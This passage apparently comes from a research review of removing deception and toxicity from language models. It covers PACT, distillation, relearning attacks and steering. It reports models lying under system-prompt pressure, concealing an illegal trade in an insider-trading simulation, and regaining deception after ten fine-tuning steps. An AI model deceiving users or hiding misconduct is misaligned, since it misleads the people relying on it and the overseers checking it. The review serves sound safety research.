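π_new(· | x, c⁺) = π_old(· | x, c⁻)

where π gives the probability of each possible response. This removed almost all the deception. But the neutral response contains no sign of the system prompt, so the model also learned to carry on as if the system prompt weren't there. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) had already described one symptom, that models trained in a similar way stop mentioning the misleading hint in their reasoning. Tang and Khanna found wider damage. QwQ had always obeyed an instruction to avoid commas, and now obeyed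 it 20% of the time. Tests of school mathematics and general knowledge missed the problem because they use no system prompt.

Their own method, PACT, makes two changes. It adds a short acknowledgement to the start of the neutral reasoning, noting that the system prompt asks for agreement and resolving to work the question out on its merits. It also trains on a retain set of harmless system-prompt tasks, with the original model's responses as targets. The loss is

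L = −log π(a + t, y | x, c⁺) − log π(r | s, u)

where a is the acknowledgement, and t and y are the neutral reasoning and answer. In the second term, r is the original response to a harmless system prompt s and user message u.

| Model and method | Deceptive answers | Correct under pressure | Secrets kept, of 30 | System instructions followed | Reasoning mentions the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
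| QwQ, before | 66.6% | 4.9% | 27 | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 22.4% | 18 | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Distillation | 0.7% | 75.9% | 2 | 74.8% | 34% |
| PACT | 1.0% | 68.9% | 28 | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| R1, before | 50.4% | 6.7% | 28 | 82.4% | 91.1% |
| NPO | 25.0% | 19.2% | 25 | 82.6% | 76% |
| Distillation | 2.5% | 53.3% | 2 | 54.8% | 14% |
| PACT | 2.5% | 45.8% | 25 | 81.4% | 97.8% |

PACT removed about as much deception as distillation and kept nearly all of the models' use of context. It needed both the acknowledgement and the retain set. With the acknowledgement alone, the models' reasoning mentioned the user again, but QwQ kept only 9 secrets and R1 only 6. With the retain set alone, they kept 26 and 24, but their reasoning mentioned the user in only 40% and 15% of cases. Most of distillation's damage to secret-keeping came from the training examples, though someone looking only at the distillation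 results might have concluded that deception and secret-keeping were too entangled to separate.

### Correct suggestions lose influence too

A remaining drawback was that PACT also made the models agree less often with correct suggestions on questions they couldn't answer by themselves. When a user suggested the correct answer to such a question, the original QwQ agreed 82% of the time and the PACT version 30%. On R1 the figure fell from 81% to 25%. Agreement with false suggestions fell from 58% to 4% on QwQ and from 45% to 2% on R1. A model that doesn't know the answer can't tell a correct suggestion from a false one, so it can hardly reject only the false ones. Tang and Khanna call this a change of policy that their definition of deception permits, and they leave open whether an assistant should defer to the user in such cases.

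Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found the same pattern with four related training methods on models with two and eight billion weights. Hints that named the right answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues also reset a few attention heads that carry hints to the answer, giving them the activations they have without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused, so training had weakened the mechanism's effect, but the models still used it.

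Tang and Khanna also tested the distilled models on other kinds of pressure to see how far the removal extended. With no system prompt, the original QwQ gave in to the user 8.8% of the time and the distilled version never did. For R1, the rate dropped from 16.9% to 3.9%. Lying in an assigned role only roughly halved, from 44% to 21% for QwQ and from 35% to 18% for R1. In a simulation of insider trading, none of the methods made the models less likely to conceal an illegal trade once they had made it.

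### Ten steps to bring it back

The researchers then trained the unlearned models for ten steps on deceptive answers and tested them on other questions. An automatic matcher flagged answers that asserted the user's false claim.

| Model | Original | After PACT | After ten removed examples | After ten examples on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 71.1% | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| R1 | 63.1% | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

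These figures somewhat overstate how much deception returned, because the matcher also flags honest mistakes. In the distilled models, where deception returned to a similar degree, a closer check confirmed 52% of the flags after training on removed examples and 61% to 69% after training on new questions. In the original models, the same check had confirmed about 93% of the flags for QwQ and 78% for R1. Even after allowing for false flags, training on ten examples with new questions restored most of the deception in the distilled models.

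Ten examples of lying might also teach a model to lie. As a partial control, Tang and Khanna gave the original models the same removed examples. QwQ then lied on 44% of the questions where it had not lied before, and R1 on 31%. Some of the return to lying is therefore probably new learning. The comparison is imperfect because the questions where a model had not lied may be the ones where lying is hardest to induce.

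Training on honest material did not undo the removal. After 100 steps of training on their own truthful answers to neutral questions, the distilled models had flag rates of only 2.2% and 5.8%. Deception returned only when the models were trained on examples of it, though very few were enough. Hazardous biology, by contrast, had returned to the circuit-breaker models during training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles.

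Tang and Khanna looked for the reason inside the distilled models. Probes could still distinguish pressured prompts from neutral ones with 93% to 99% accuracy, about as well as before. Early-layer activations still separated the two kinds of prompt along much the same direction. Near the output, however, the average position of pressured prompts along that direction had changed sign, from +176 to −171 on QwQ. The researchers suggest that the model still detects the pressure and then applies a late correction, which a few training steps can cancel.

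The flip is consistent with that account but doesn't prove it. A model has to represent its system prompt to keep secrets, so finding the context inside the model isn't evidence of a hidden tendency to deceive. A probe trained to predict which questions the original model would give in on did little better than chance, so the researchers couldn't check whether any such tendency had survived.

The PACT models thus lost little of their other abilities, but the deception returned quickly, probably because the removal left nearly everything that deception requires. The models could still read the system prompt, understand what the user believed and write a persuasive falsehood, so retraining only had to restore the link between the pressure and the false answer. Such a small change would also explain why their other abilities survived. Removing a tendency with little damage to other abilities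 therefore doesn't show that the removal will last.

Making the removal last longer also made the models less likely to follow harmless system instructions. Tang and Khanna added a term that simulates an attacker's training during unlearning and rewards the model for staying honest afterwards. With this term, training on ten removed examples raised the distilled models' flag rates only to 4.0% on QwQ and 10.7% on R1, though 25 examples raised QwQ's rate to 85.7%. Compared with distillation on the same data, obedience to harmless system instructions fell from 89.4% to 70.6% on QwQ and from 64.2% to 45.0% on R1. Tang and Khanna have not yet combined the term with PACT.

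### How preference training avoids toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar kind of removal for toxic language in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights, using direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of texts to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

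Some feed-forward slots had value vectors that promoted insults and obscenities, and training had hardly changed these vectors. It had shifted the activations reaching the slots, so prompts triggered them less strongly. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven such slots by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458. They concluded that training had bypassed the toxic features without removing them. Amplifying those slots might make any model more toxic, so the close match with the original score matters less than the fact that the slots still worked.

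Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In four models, the weaker activity of the toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts spread across all the feed-forward neurons. Training barely changed the value vectors, so the toxic features survived in these models too.

### Different objectives for knowledge and toxicity

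If toxicity is spread so widely, a method designed to remove facts may not suit it. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested this on four models with seven or eight billion weights. For dangerous knowledge, they used a variant of RMU, the method that scrambles activations on hazardous text. The same objective lowered toxicity by only 2% to 3%. An objective designed for toxicity lowered it by 6% to 24%. It minimises

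L_F = Σᵢ (hᵢ · wᵢ)²

where hᵢ is layer i's activation at the last token of a toxic text and wᵢ is the direction that a probe on that layer associates with toxicity. If h is (3, 4) and w is (0.6, 0.8), the product is 5 and the layer adds 25 to the loss. Turning h to (4, −3) keeps its length but brings the loss to zero. The main experiments did this at nine layers.

Atil and colleagues attribute the difference to how models represent each target. Recalling a fact depends on fairly specific words and layers, so disrupting the representation there can block recall. The direction for toxicity changes from layer to layer, and in Llama the directions for most pairs of layers had a similarity below 0.5. Toxicity blocked at one layer could therefore re-emerge at another. Also in Llama, changing one or two layers had almost no effect, while changing three or more generally worked better.

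The overall score multiplies forgetting by the remaining general knowledge, after correcting for guessing. "Tailored" means the objective designed for each target.

| Model | Knowledge: before | RMU | Tailored | Toxicity: before | RMU | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
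| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The tailored toxicity objective did best on every model, though three of the gains are small. The score of 0.00 for dangerous knowledge on Llama probably means general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. RMU barely improved on doing nothing in three of the four models, far short of its results in *The WMDP Benchmark*, so its settings may have been poor. Atil and colleagues report no test of the toxicity objective on dangerous knowledge, so their results support only half of the claim that each target needs its own objective. They also did not test whether either removal lasts.

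### More toxic training text, easier control

Krishnan and colleagues found that repetition makes facts harder to remove, but some repetition may make toxicity easier to remove. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on ordinary web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum full of abuse. They then steered each model's activations away from toxicity as it generated text. The table shows loss on ordinary text, where lower is better.

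| Training text and steering | Toxicity score, out of 100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, no steering | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 2.65 |

Weak steering of the model trained on 10% toxic text produced less toxicity than strong steering of the clean model, with much less damage to ordinary text. Preference training also worked better on it, lowering toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. With more than 10% toxic text, the benefit of steering shrank.

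Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to lower entanglement. They define a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's, so steering a highly entangled feature also moves another one. In a toy transformer, a rare feature's entanglement fell as the feature became more common in training. They didn't compute this measure in the larger models, but they found that probes detected toxicity more accurately in a model trained on 25% toxic text. This fits the explanation but is weaker evidence for it. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the steering and get the more toxic model, just as they could leave out the rotation that Turani and colleagues used on cyber knowledge.
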